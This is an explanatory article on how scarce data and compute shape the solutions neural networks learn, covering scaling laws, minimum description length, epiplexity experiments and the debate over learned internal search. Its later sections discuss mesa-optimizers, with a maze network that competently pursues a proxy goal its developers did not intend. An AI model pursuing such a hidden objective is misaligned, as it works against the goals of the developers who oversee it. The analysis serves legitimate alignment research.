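# How scarce data and scarce compute shape what neural networks learn

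## The two shortages and the kinds of solution a network can learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets using examples. Usually many different settings fit the examples equally well. One setting may amount to a lookup table of the training data and another to a general rule, and the difference shows only when the network is given new inputs. The setting that training finds depends on the network's design, the training method, and whether data or compute is in short supply. Training is data-limited when the supply of distinct examples holds back the result, and compute-limited when the number of arithmetic operations available does. The outcome matters for AI safety because some of the possible solutions are procedures that plan towards a goal, which may not be the goal the developer intended.

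### Parameters, tokens and operations

Most of the large-scale evidence on scarcity comes from language models, which learn to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that followed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss after pretraining as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

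Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Training can make any change that lowers the loss on the training text, regardless of the kind of solution it contributes to.

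Four quantities describe such a run, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, use a convenient notation for them. The model has N parameters. The developer has U unique tokens, meaning distinct pieces of text counted once however often they come round again. An epoch is one pass over that text, so R epochs give D = RU training tokens. The standard estimate of training compute is then

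C = 6ND = 6NRU

operations. The 6 comes from counting the work per weight and per token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to compute the gradient.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, for example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters for 16 epochs on 200 million unique tokens. That makes D = 3.2 billion training tokens and C = 6 × 300 million × 3.2 billion, or about 5.8 × 10^18 operations. Counting repeats, they used nearly 11 training tokens per parameter, but only two thirds of a unique token per parameter.

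### The Chinchilla formula

How should a developer divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text? The usual starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known after their model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on text held back from training, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to many smaller runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) interprets E as the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because the preceding text rarely determines the next word completely. It interprets the second term as the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third as the loss added by training on too little text.

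With C fixed, a larger N forces a smaller D. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a one percent increase in either N or D would reduce the loss by the same amount. If α and β are about equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of C, so their ratio stays constant. For Chinchilla, the ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

That number is a rule of thumb. Chai and Xiong get about 25 in their own runs on fresh text, and Lovelace and colleagues note that the ratio shifts with the dataset and the training set-up. Developers who expect heavy use of a model also train with more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues put current practice in such cases as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

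Under the rule of 20, the worked budget above would go to a model of about 220 million parameters trained on 4.4 billion fresh tokens. Kim and colleagues used only 200 million fresh tokens, 22 times fewer, so their run is data-limited by design. With that much text, a developer who followed the rule would have trained a model of only 10 million parameters, using one 480th of the compute.

The formula also gives a practical test for telling the two shortages apart. While fresh text is plentiful, extra operations can increase both N and D, which shrinks the terms for N and D in the formula. Once the text runs out, D can grow only through R, and the formula becomes less reliable because it assumes that every training token is unique. The section on language models trained on repeated text covers how much a repeated token is worth.

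### Which shortage binds now

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. Under the square-root rule, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand for fresh tokens would double every year.

The existing stock is large, though. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate excludes text whose quality is too low and already allows for training on the same text more than once, so the number of distinct usable tokens is smaller. New webpages add less human writing than their number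 suggests. In *A third of the new web is now machine-written*, Linford (2026) reports that Pew analyzed nearly half a million English-language webpages and found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch.

The newest evidence on compute comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

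At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens. That is a sixteenth of the 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's central estimate, so by this arithmetic general web text does not yet limit a run of that size. Using all 300 trillion tokens in a single pass at the same ratio would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 270 times as much compute. Compute for training runs would reach that level after four more years of fourfold annual growth, or after two and a half years if the stock of text is at the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

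The shortage is more pressing than the totals imply, partly because no developer holds the whole stock and a model trained at hundreds of tokens per parameter uses text much faster, but mainly because of quality. Lovelace and colleagues grant that raw text is abundant but still call data the bottleneck, because developers now filter aggressively and repeat the best subsets. They add that in mathematics, code and languages with little written material, the available data are often orders of magnitude smaller than what the compute budget could use.

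Kaplan explains the modest training runs by saying that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The fullest account outside Anthropic, the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* independently estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year, which is consistent with Kaplan's explanation.

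Some of what is called algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of the public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations of compute, newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was small and covered only public recipes and text, but it suggests that better text has contributed more to progress than better model design.

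Compute is still scarce, however. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending is also growing, by a factor of three a year, and those sums cover far more than training runs. A leading laboratory can therefore be short of good mathematical text for pretraining and chips for its experiments at the same time.

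### Shortages that look alike

"Little data" and "little compute" each cover several conditions, and a simple task helps distinguish them. Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze with a start and an exit marked, and must output the moves from the start to the exit.

A developer could collect a million pairs of start and exit from the same ten mazes. That gives a million examples but only ten tasks, and a network that has memorized the ten floor plans can handle every new pair in those mazes. Ten thousand examples, each from a different maze, provide a hundredth of the data but a thousand times the task diversity, and memorizing those floor plans doesn't help the network with the next maze.

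Training compute also differs from compute per answer, the operations a trained network may use to produce one output. A language model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it produces, however long it was trained. The small models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter used a great deal of training compute but have little compute per answer. A trained model can use more compute per answer by writing out intermediate steps before it replies. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used on a task in training.

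Compute can be limited by using a smaller model or a shorter training run. Training a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^18 operations, and so does training a model of a billion parameters on a billion tokens. The larger model has ten times as much room to store what it learns, but it sees a tenth of the text and has less time to adjust. Experiments that shrink the model and experiments that stop training early both count as low-compute experiments, but they could easily lead to different conclusions about what scarcity does.

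### Five ways to fit the same mazes

Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 mazes, each on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins the start and the exit. The exit is a green square, which happens to be in the top right corner of every training maze. At least five quite different procedures would give the correct route for all 10,000 mazes.

The first solution is a table of stored routes. The network recognizes each maze from some detail of its walls and produces the route stored for it. This is a memorizing solution, a learned procedure that depends on stored details of the training examples or tasks and fails on new ones.

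A generalizing solution also works on new examples or tasks from the same source. For mazes without loops, one such solution is to fill in every dead end, then the dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. The procedure never lists or compares routes.

Heuristics are narrow shortcuts that map features of the input to outputs without comparing alternatives. A network that solves mazes might learn to take the branch that leads up and to the right at a fork, or to skip a corridor that visibly closes after three cells. Enough of these rules, with enough exceptions, will cover the whole training set and solve most new mazes.

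Search means generating several candidate answers or plans, evaluating them and returning the best. A network that searches would extend routes from the start in every direction, check whether each one ends on the green square, and output the one that does.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, whose objective may differ from the training objective. For example, a network trained to reach a green square in a maze might search over routes and score each one by how close it comes to the top right corner. If the square is in that corner in every training maze, the two objectives can't be told apart during training. If someone then moves the square, the network will still plan a competent route to the corner.

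| Solution | New maze, exit in the usual corner | New maze, exit moved | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored routes | Fails | Fails | Storage, growing with the number of training mazes |
| Filling dead ends | Correct | Correct | Steps per answer |
| Shortcuts | Mostly correct | Often wrong | Storage, growing with the number of shortcuts |
| Search for the green square | Correct | Correct | Steps per answer |
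| Search for the corner | Correct | Goes to the old corner | Steps per answer |

The five terms overlap. "Memorizing" and "generalizing" describe how a solution performs on new cases, while the other three describe how it works internally. A search that succeeds on new mazes is also a generalizing solution. If that search determines what the network outputs, the network is also a mesa-optimizer whose objective happens to match the intended one. The inner optimization can also be a learning procedure instead of a search over routes. For example, a network that receives a few solved mazes along with a new one might fit a small model to the solved mazes while processing the input.

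The last column of the table connects the solutions to the two shortages. A route of 60 moves takes about 120 bits to write down, so a lookup table needs 1.2 million bits for 10,000 mazes and 1.2 billion for ten million, not counting the bits needed to recognize each maze. The rule for filling dead ends is the same size in both cases. Going through the 10,000 mazes a thousand times gives gradient descent far more steps to write the lookup table without making it any longer. This is the basic reason to expect memorizing when data are scarce.

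Scarce training compute has no such consistent effect on which solution a network learns. Using a smaller network reduces compute, but it leaves less room for the table and probably fewer steps per answer for a search. A shorter run on fresh mazes also reduces compute and doesn't reduce that room, but the network is trained on each maze only once and has little chance to store it.

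## Formal theory: short programs, fast programs and limited observers

Information theory provides a way to compare a stored table with a general rule by adding the bits needed to write down each solution to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Which solution has the smallest total depends on the amount of data. If running time is limited, it can also depend on the available compute.

### The two-part code

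Imagine a sender who must transmit the answers to n training examples to a receiver who already has the questions. The sender can transmit a program H that predicts the answers, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. The total cost in bits is

L(H) + sum over the n examples of log2(1/P)

where L(H) is the length of the program and P is the probability it gives to the correct answer. An answer with probability 1 costs nothing, and one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the program with the lowest total.

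Suppose that each question has 1,024 equally likely answers. Listing one answer takes 10 bits, so listing the answers to n examples takes 10n bits. Suppose also that a 50,000-bit rule gets every answer right. The list and the rule are the same length at 5,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the list takes 10,000 bits and the rule is five times as long. With 100,000 examples, the list takes a million bits and the rule still takes 50,000.

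When a shortcut is available, it takes more data before the rule gives the shortest description. For example, a shortcut might take 1,000 bits to describe and narrow every question down to four equally likely answers, so that each example needs another 2 bits to pick out the right one. Its total for n examples is 1,000 + 2n bits, which is shorter than both the table and the rule from 125 examples up to 24,500. The rule therefore needs nearly five times as much data to become the shortest description as it would if the table were the only alternative.

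The sender can put the 10n bits for storing the table in either part of the code, by transmitting a program that contains the table or an empty program followed by a list of answers. A network that has memorized its training set therefore has about the same description length as one that has learned nothing, despite its much lower training loss.

The receiver needs each answer only once, so repeating the data makes no difference to these totals.

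The figure of 50,000 bits depends on the language in which the sender writes programs. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, express this as a prior, which gives every program a probability α(H) before any data arrive, with L(H) = log2(1/α(H)). No language can give every predictor a short description, because at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). For a neural network, the design and the training method together serve as the language.

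A learner's built-in preferences therefore matter more when data are scarce, because L(H) stays fixed while the number of bits needed to store unpredicted answers grows with every example. If we ignore the shortcut, a learner that needs 50,000 bits for the rule will store the answers when it has 3,000 examples. With the same number of examples, a learner whose design suits the rule better and needs only 20,000 bits for it will use the rule. With 10,000 examples, both use the rule.

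Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that memorizing is the rational choice when there is too little data to justify describing any structure. The same tradeoff between a fixed penalty and a penalty per example underlies the critical dataset size in grokking (delayed generalization in small networks) and a Bayesian model of in-context strategies, both discussed in later sections.

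### A limit on running time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Running time doesn't matter, so a short program counts as a good description even if it takes a billion years to run. The time-bounded version, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in at most t steps. It never rises as t increases, because a larger limit admits more programs.

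*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a short program for playing chess well with a fast one. The short program, minimax, tries every move and every reply to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. It plays perfectly and the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, is a much longer program because its network has tens of millions of parameters, but it can run within a time limit that rules out minimax.

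Minimax is pure search, so here the limit rules it out and favours stored knowledge. The limit can still allow some search, as in AlphaZero, which runs a small search guided by its network.

Suppose the worked example has one more candidate, a slow rule that is always right, takes only 2,000 bits to write, and needs a million steps per answer. The 50,000-bit rule needs a thousand steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, the slow rule gives a shorter total description than the fast one for any amount of data. A limit of 10,000 steps per answer excludes the slow rule and leaves the fast rule as the best exact solution.

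Levin complexity penalizes running time more gently than a hard limit does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defines it as the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. In the example, the slow rule's Levin complexity is about 2,020 bits and the fast rule's is 50,010. The slow rule would have to become about 2^48,000 times slower before the fast rule had the lower total. A hard limit is a better model of a neural network, which has a fixed number of layers to compute each output.

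The hard limit has a theoretical drawback, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out: time-bounded complexity depends on the machine. A task that takes few steps on one machine may take many on another, and no machine is the correct choice. Changing the machine shifts ordinary Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but under a time limit it can determine which programs are admissible.

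### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues combine the two-part code with a hard time limit to define how much a limited observer can learn from a source of data. Let X be a random dataset from the source. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for X, and draw samples of it, within T steps, let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over datasets. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

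- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program. It measures structure that the observer can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))], is the cost of what remains unpredictable within the time limit.

A run of fair coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a tiny one that gives every sequence the same probability. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. The time limit matters for the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could reduce the string to its seed, but one limited to efficient programs can't tell it from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity is close to a constant.

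Nobody can search through all programs, so the measurements use neural networks of many sizes. The area between a network's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of program length. This area is large if the network improves steadily over a long run, and small if it learns everything at once or learns nothing.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a method that gives a more rigorous estimate. A student network generates candidate training samples, and a teacher network selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone who has the list of selections can repeat the student's training exactly, so the length of that list is a valid description length for the student. Each selection takes few bits to encode when the two networks nearly agree.

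The time limit T in these measurements covers the operations for both training the network and running it on the dataset. A smaller T therefore means less training compute and less compute per answer, so the experiments can't fully separate their effects.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update simultaneously in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a next value to each, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

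Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. They used networks with between one and nine layers and measured information for a test set of 100 million tokens. Although the three programs that generated the data were almost identical, the results had little in common:

| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
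|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Made no progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, with recurring patterns | Kept falling as compute grew | Medium | High |

The length of the true rule is therefore a poor predictor of what a limited network will learn. Rule 30 is as short as the others, but at these budgets its output was effectively noise to the networks. More examples wouldn't help such a network, and if it trained on the same ones repeatedly, it could reduce its training loss only by memorizing them.

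#### Hidden inputs

The next experiment made the data harder to predict than to generate. The starting row had 32 cells, rule 30 ran for only four steps, and the researchers hid the first h cells from the network, with h between 0 and 5. A program can generate this data by running the rule and then deleting those cells, but to predict the result well, a network has to work out what the missing cells could have been.

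The networks' loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum for h unknown cells. The compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues find this consistent with a procedure that runs the rule on all 2^h possible starting rows and eliminates candidates as the output appears. Epiplexity also rose with h.

A network that worked this way would be searching, but the researchers inferred the procedure from the loss curves without inspecting the networks. Five hidden cells give only 32 candidates, few enough that a collection of learned patterns might also handle them.

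In a related experiment, each sequence came from a random process with eight symbols, in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. The input gave the network some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The networks reached a loss that requires both using the given probabilities and estimating the hidden ones from the symbols seen so far. The program that generated the data did no estimating, so the networks learned an estimation procedure that was not in the program. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the probabilities were hidden.

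#### Predicting directly or step by step

The clearest test of the time limit used rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first predicted intermediate rows, each from the ones before. The version with 16 stages had to advance the automaton only four steps at a time. Finzi and colleagues counted the intermediate rows toward both the time limit and the description length, and found that versions with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction.

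At low budgets, the direct networks gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose with compute. Past a certain budget, the 16-stage networks gave the shortest description instead, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

According to the researchers, unrolling lets a network repeatedly apply the short local rule, which takes few bits to describe but many operations to run. A network without enough compute to do this has to learn the patterns that travel along the row, called gliders, and what happens when they collide. Each pattern it learns improves its predictions but lengthens its program. In this case, limited compute led to a more complicated solution than ample compute did.

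This account of what the networks learned is inferred from their measured lengths and losses. The abrupt drop comes from comparing the best of many separate training runs at each budget, and no single network changed its solution. The experiment shows which solution performs better at each budget. But because the step-by-step networks had the intermediate rows as training targets, it leaves open whether gradient descent would find their solution from the final rows alone.

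### Four combinations of data and compute

The worked example now has four candidates: storing the answers, which takes 10 bits per answer; the shortcut, which takes 1,000 + 2n bits; the fast rule, which takes 50,000 bits; and the slow rule, which takes 2,000 bits. The example gives a prediction for each combination of data and compute if 1,000 examples count as scarce data, 100,000 examples count as ample data, and a limit of 10,000 steps per answer counts as scarce compute.

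| Distinct data | Compute per answer | Cheapest candidate | Predicted kind of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | Shortcut, 3,000 bits | Heuristics with stored exceptions, or pure storage if data are scarcer still |
| Scarce | Ample | Slow rule, 2,000 bits | A short procedure with many steps, such as a search or a simulation |
| Ample | Scarce | Fast rule, 50,000 bits | A large body of learned patterns |
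| Ample | Ample | Slow rule, 2,000 bits | A short procedure with many steps, if one exists |

Finzi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited compute, a larger dataset never makes the best program shorter. A longer program is worth its extra bits only if it predicts each example better, and the total advantage grows with every example added. The argument also holds under a fixed limit on steps per answer, because the limit excludes the same programs whatever the size of the dataset.

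More compute, by contrast, can make the learned program either shorter or longer. A higher compute limit allows slower programs, which may be shorter than the fast ones they replace, as with rule 54. It also lets training pick up more patterns, which makes the learned program longer. Finzi and colleagues expect the second effect to dominate for natural data, because any short program that generated human text from first principles would take far too long to run. Using the Chinchilla formula, they estimate that epiplexity for text grows as T^0.19 when compute is the main constraint. At that rate, ten times the compute increases epiplexity by only about half. With unlimited compute, ten times the data would increase it about fivefold.

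The table suggests that scarce data alone favour short programs, not search in particular. A short program can be slow without being a search, as when it runs a cellular automaton or fills in the dead ends of a maze. A search is likely only if it is the shortest program that predicts well and the network has enough compute per answer to run it. The argument that mesa-optimizers are favoured because they compress well, discussed in the next section, depends on both conditions.

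### From ideal codes to gradient descent

All of these predictions are about the shortest description, but gradient descent does not search for it. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training examples, which corresponds to the second part of the code, but has no term for the length of the program. Any preference for short programs has to come from the network's design, the starting weights, the order in which the network learns things, or regularization.

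Marty and colleagues tested whether trained networks nevertheless change solutions where the two-part code predicts they will. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue, and its colour was simpler but less reliable. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and switched to shape when it was larger.

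In another version, the images carried watermarks from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network could use them only if it memorized the bank. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. More data therefore made them more robust up to a point and then less robust, because the watermarks would not help on images from a new source. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

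The agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how Marty and colleagues measured length. They estimated the length of each solution from how quickly similar networks learned it in isolation, so "short" in their results means easy for that kind of network to learn from few examples. The experiment supports the trade-off between ease and accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence about whether networks find short programs in the ordinary sense.

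A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its program length. Qiu and colleagues compared models that reached the same loss and found that the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. Some of the reduction came from the extra compute that larger models use to decode their descriptions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that shrinking a network to save compute pushes it towards a simpler solution.

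The same researchers also trained a model for many epochs on 100 million tokens. The penalty for the model's description length rose faster than its training loss fell, so their upper bound on its loss on new text was lowest after about one epoch. This fits the expectation that repetition adds stored detail. However, their measure exaggerates the effect somewhat because it counts everything the model learns during training without subtracting what it later forgets.

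In two other experiments, gradient descent failed to find a short solution or moved away from one. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, then tested them on inputs outside the training range. They included description length in the training objective, in a form that gradient descent can optimize. They also compiled a correct program into a transformer's weights to show how good a solution the objective allowed.

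| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss and description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Loss and description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scored far better on the objective than the solution reached by training from random weights, whose description was more than 3,000 times as long. Gradient descent can therefore fail to reach a short program that fits the data perfectly, even when that program scores far better on the objective.

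Even a network that starts at the right solution may not stay there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, took small networks that already solved simple language tasks exactly, such as checking that brackets match, and trained them further. Gradient descent moved the weights away from the exact solution and increased the test loss, with or without standard penalties on large weights. A finite training set has accidental regularities, and fitting them lowers the training loss.

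Their measure of description length has no gradient, so they could not use it as a penalty in gradient descent. They instead compared penalties using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those that score best. In the bracket task, the exact network took 113 bits. With a penalty on squared weights, it grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss rose to 10.7 percent above the optimum. With a penalty on description length, it stayed at 113 bits and its test loss stayed within 0.1 percent of the optimum.

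Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is thus no substitute for a penalty on program length. Abudy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. Weight decay penalizes 0.1 more because it is larger, even though it is simpler to write as a fraction (1/10 rather than 1117/50,000).

These failures matter most for the rows of the table with ample compute, which predict that a short, slow procedure will replace a longer one. In the parity experiment, the researchers had to compile the short program themselves, and for rule 54 they supplied the intermediate steps. The networks with hidden inputs may have found such a procedure unaided, but only inspecting their internal workings could confirm it.

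## The argument over whether training selects for internal search

A search procedure can be short to write down and slow to run, so it is an obvious candidate for what training might find when short, slow programs have the advantage. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training may produce such procedures without anyone intending it, and they called the resulting models mesa-optimizers. They ran no experiments, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

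### Why training might produce a search

To perform well on a hard task, a network has to select one of a few good responses from a great many possible ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do the selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do some of it for each input by comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues accept that tuning, which produces a collection of heuristics, usually has the advantage when developers spend far more compute on training a network than on running it.

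The balance changes when the tasks are diverse. Suppose an environment has N kinds of instance, and each needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total, and it takes f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself. The remainder goes into tuning, spread over the N instances, so each instance receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits altogether. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds a bit to every instance and takes f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from it, so more search is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is smaller than N.

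Suppose each extra bit of search requires 1,000 bits of training. With ten mazes, those 1,000 bits could instead give every maze 100 bits of tuning, which is far better than one bit of search. With 10,000 mazes, they would give each maze only a tenth of a bit, so search is better. This comparison doesn't depend on P, so in this model a smaller training budget doesn't change whether search is preferable. It can still rule search out, because f(x) can't exceed P. N counts tasks, not examples, so a million examples from the same ten mazes would not favour search.

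The model's weakest assumption is that the instances have nothing in common. Real mazes and chess positions share a lot of structure, and a heuristic that works on one often works on many others, so training doesn't have to divide its effort among N separate instances. A commenter on the forum version of the paper also doubted that f(x) could be the same in every environment, since a good optimizer needs knowledge of its domain.

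Compression is a separate reason to expect search. A program that works out good chess moves, such as minimax, is far shorter than a table of moves for every position, so training that favors compact solutions should favor search. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favor compact solutions because of explicit penalties on the weights, network designs that make simple functions easier to fit, and limited model size, which rewards getting as much performance as possible from each weight.

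Compression could favor search even with a single task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on one maze, which is so long that a list of its turns takes more bits than a general path-finding program. The shortest solution would then be the general program, which would solve every maze even though the training data contained only one.

Recent works still repeat the argument. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives compression and diverse tasks as reasons to expect mesa-optimizers in capable systems, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that mesa-optimizers could also arise in models trained to predict the next word.

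### Conditions on the task and the training process

Hubinger and colleagues list several conditions that would make search more or less likely. Some depend on the data and others on compute.

| Condition | Expected effect on search | Shortage it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks with a common high-level structure | More | Data (task diversity) |
| Humans in the environment or behind the data | More, since predicting people who plan may require planning | Data (content) |
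| Preference for short descriptions | More | Data, because built-in preferences matter most when examples are few |
| Large model capacity | More algorithms available, but less pressure to compress | Compute, in both directions |
| Reachability by small improvements | Search appears only if a path leads to it | Training compute, indirectly |
| Preference for fast procedures | Less | Compute per answer |
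| Memory carried from one step to the next | More | Compute per answer |
| Search already built in by the developer | Less need to learn it | Compute per answer |

Reachability may be the hardest condition to meet. Gradient descent makes only small changes that lower the loss, and part of a search procedure may not lower it. The parity networks of Shaw and colleagues had a similar problem with a much simpler procedure. They never learned a short program that would have scored far better.

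### The cost of search within a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that training doesn't reward short algorithms enough to favor search, though he accepts that search is short to write down. Programmers write short programs because their time costs more than computer time, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size the developer has already fixed. As an example, Vendrov considers a network limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the network uses some of these resources to generate and reject candidates, it has less left for computing a better answer directly.

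Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a penalty on running time would discourage search, so the two sides agree about the direction of both pressures. They disagree about how strong the pressure for short descriptions is. Vendrov thinks gradient descent prefers small weights, which is not the same as preferring short descriptions. Abudy and colleagues' finding that weight decay is no substitute for a penalty on program length supports him.

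Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, the favourite illustration of the compression argument. Without shortcuts, a direct policy has little advantage over search, so even a weak preference for simplicity could lead training to select search.

His objection also applies only to search. A network could still steer towards a goal as a thermostat does, by repeatedly reducing the difference between the actual and desired states.

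### The maze in bits and layers

A rough calculation for randomized mazes illustrates both arguments. The routes in the 15 by 15 mazes were about 60 moves long, or 120 bits each at two bits per move. If a program for step-by-step search takes 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of code, it is shorter than a table of routes when there are more than 33 mazes. For the program to be shorter than the route through a single maze, that route would have to be longer than 2,000 moves, which is impossible on a grid of 225 cells.

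The search spreads out from the starting cell by one cell per round. Even if the network updates all the cells at once, the search takes 60 rounds to reach the exit and up to 60 more to trace the route back. A network with 50 serial steps that completes one round per step would stop before it found the exit.

A procedure that takes fewer rounds than step-by-step search would fit within Vendrov's budget, although it uses several hundred times as much arithmetic. The network could keep a table of distances between all pairs of cells and, in each round, combine the known distances through every possible midpoint. Each round doubles the length of route it can measure, so six rounds cover routes of up to 64 moves. Two more rounds can pick out the cells on the route and put them in order. Each doubling takes 225³, or about 11 million, additions and comparisons, and the table takes about 51 kilobytes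 at one byte per distance.

| Procedure | Bits for 10,000 mazes | Bits for ten million mazes | Serial rounds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of routes | 1.2 million | 1.2 billion | A few |
| Step-by-step search | 4,000 | 4,000 | About 120 |
| Distance doubling (assumed length) | 8,000 | 8,000 | About 8 |

The program lengths assume a language with loops, but a standard network has no loops. Each layer has its own weights, so a network must store a procedure 120 times to repeat it 120 times. If the repeated part accounts for 3,000 of the 4,000 bits, the network's version of step-by-step search takes about 361,000 bits. The table of routes is then shorter for up to about 3,000 mazes instead of 33. Search loses much of its compression advantage, and the network still needs 120 layers to run it.

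### Search guided by heuristics

One commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to run a much more efficient search. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives a formal version of this tradeoff, in which learned knowledge that shortens the description of a solution by Δ bits makes a universal search procedure 2^Δ times faster. If a solution takes 30 bits to describe and the network can test only about 1,000 candidates, which covers about 10 bits, the other 20 bits have to come from what it has learned. Less compute per answer would therefore shift the mixture towards heuristics without necessarily eliminating search.

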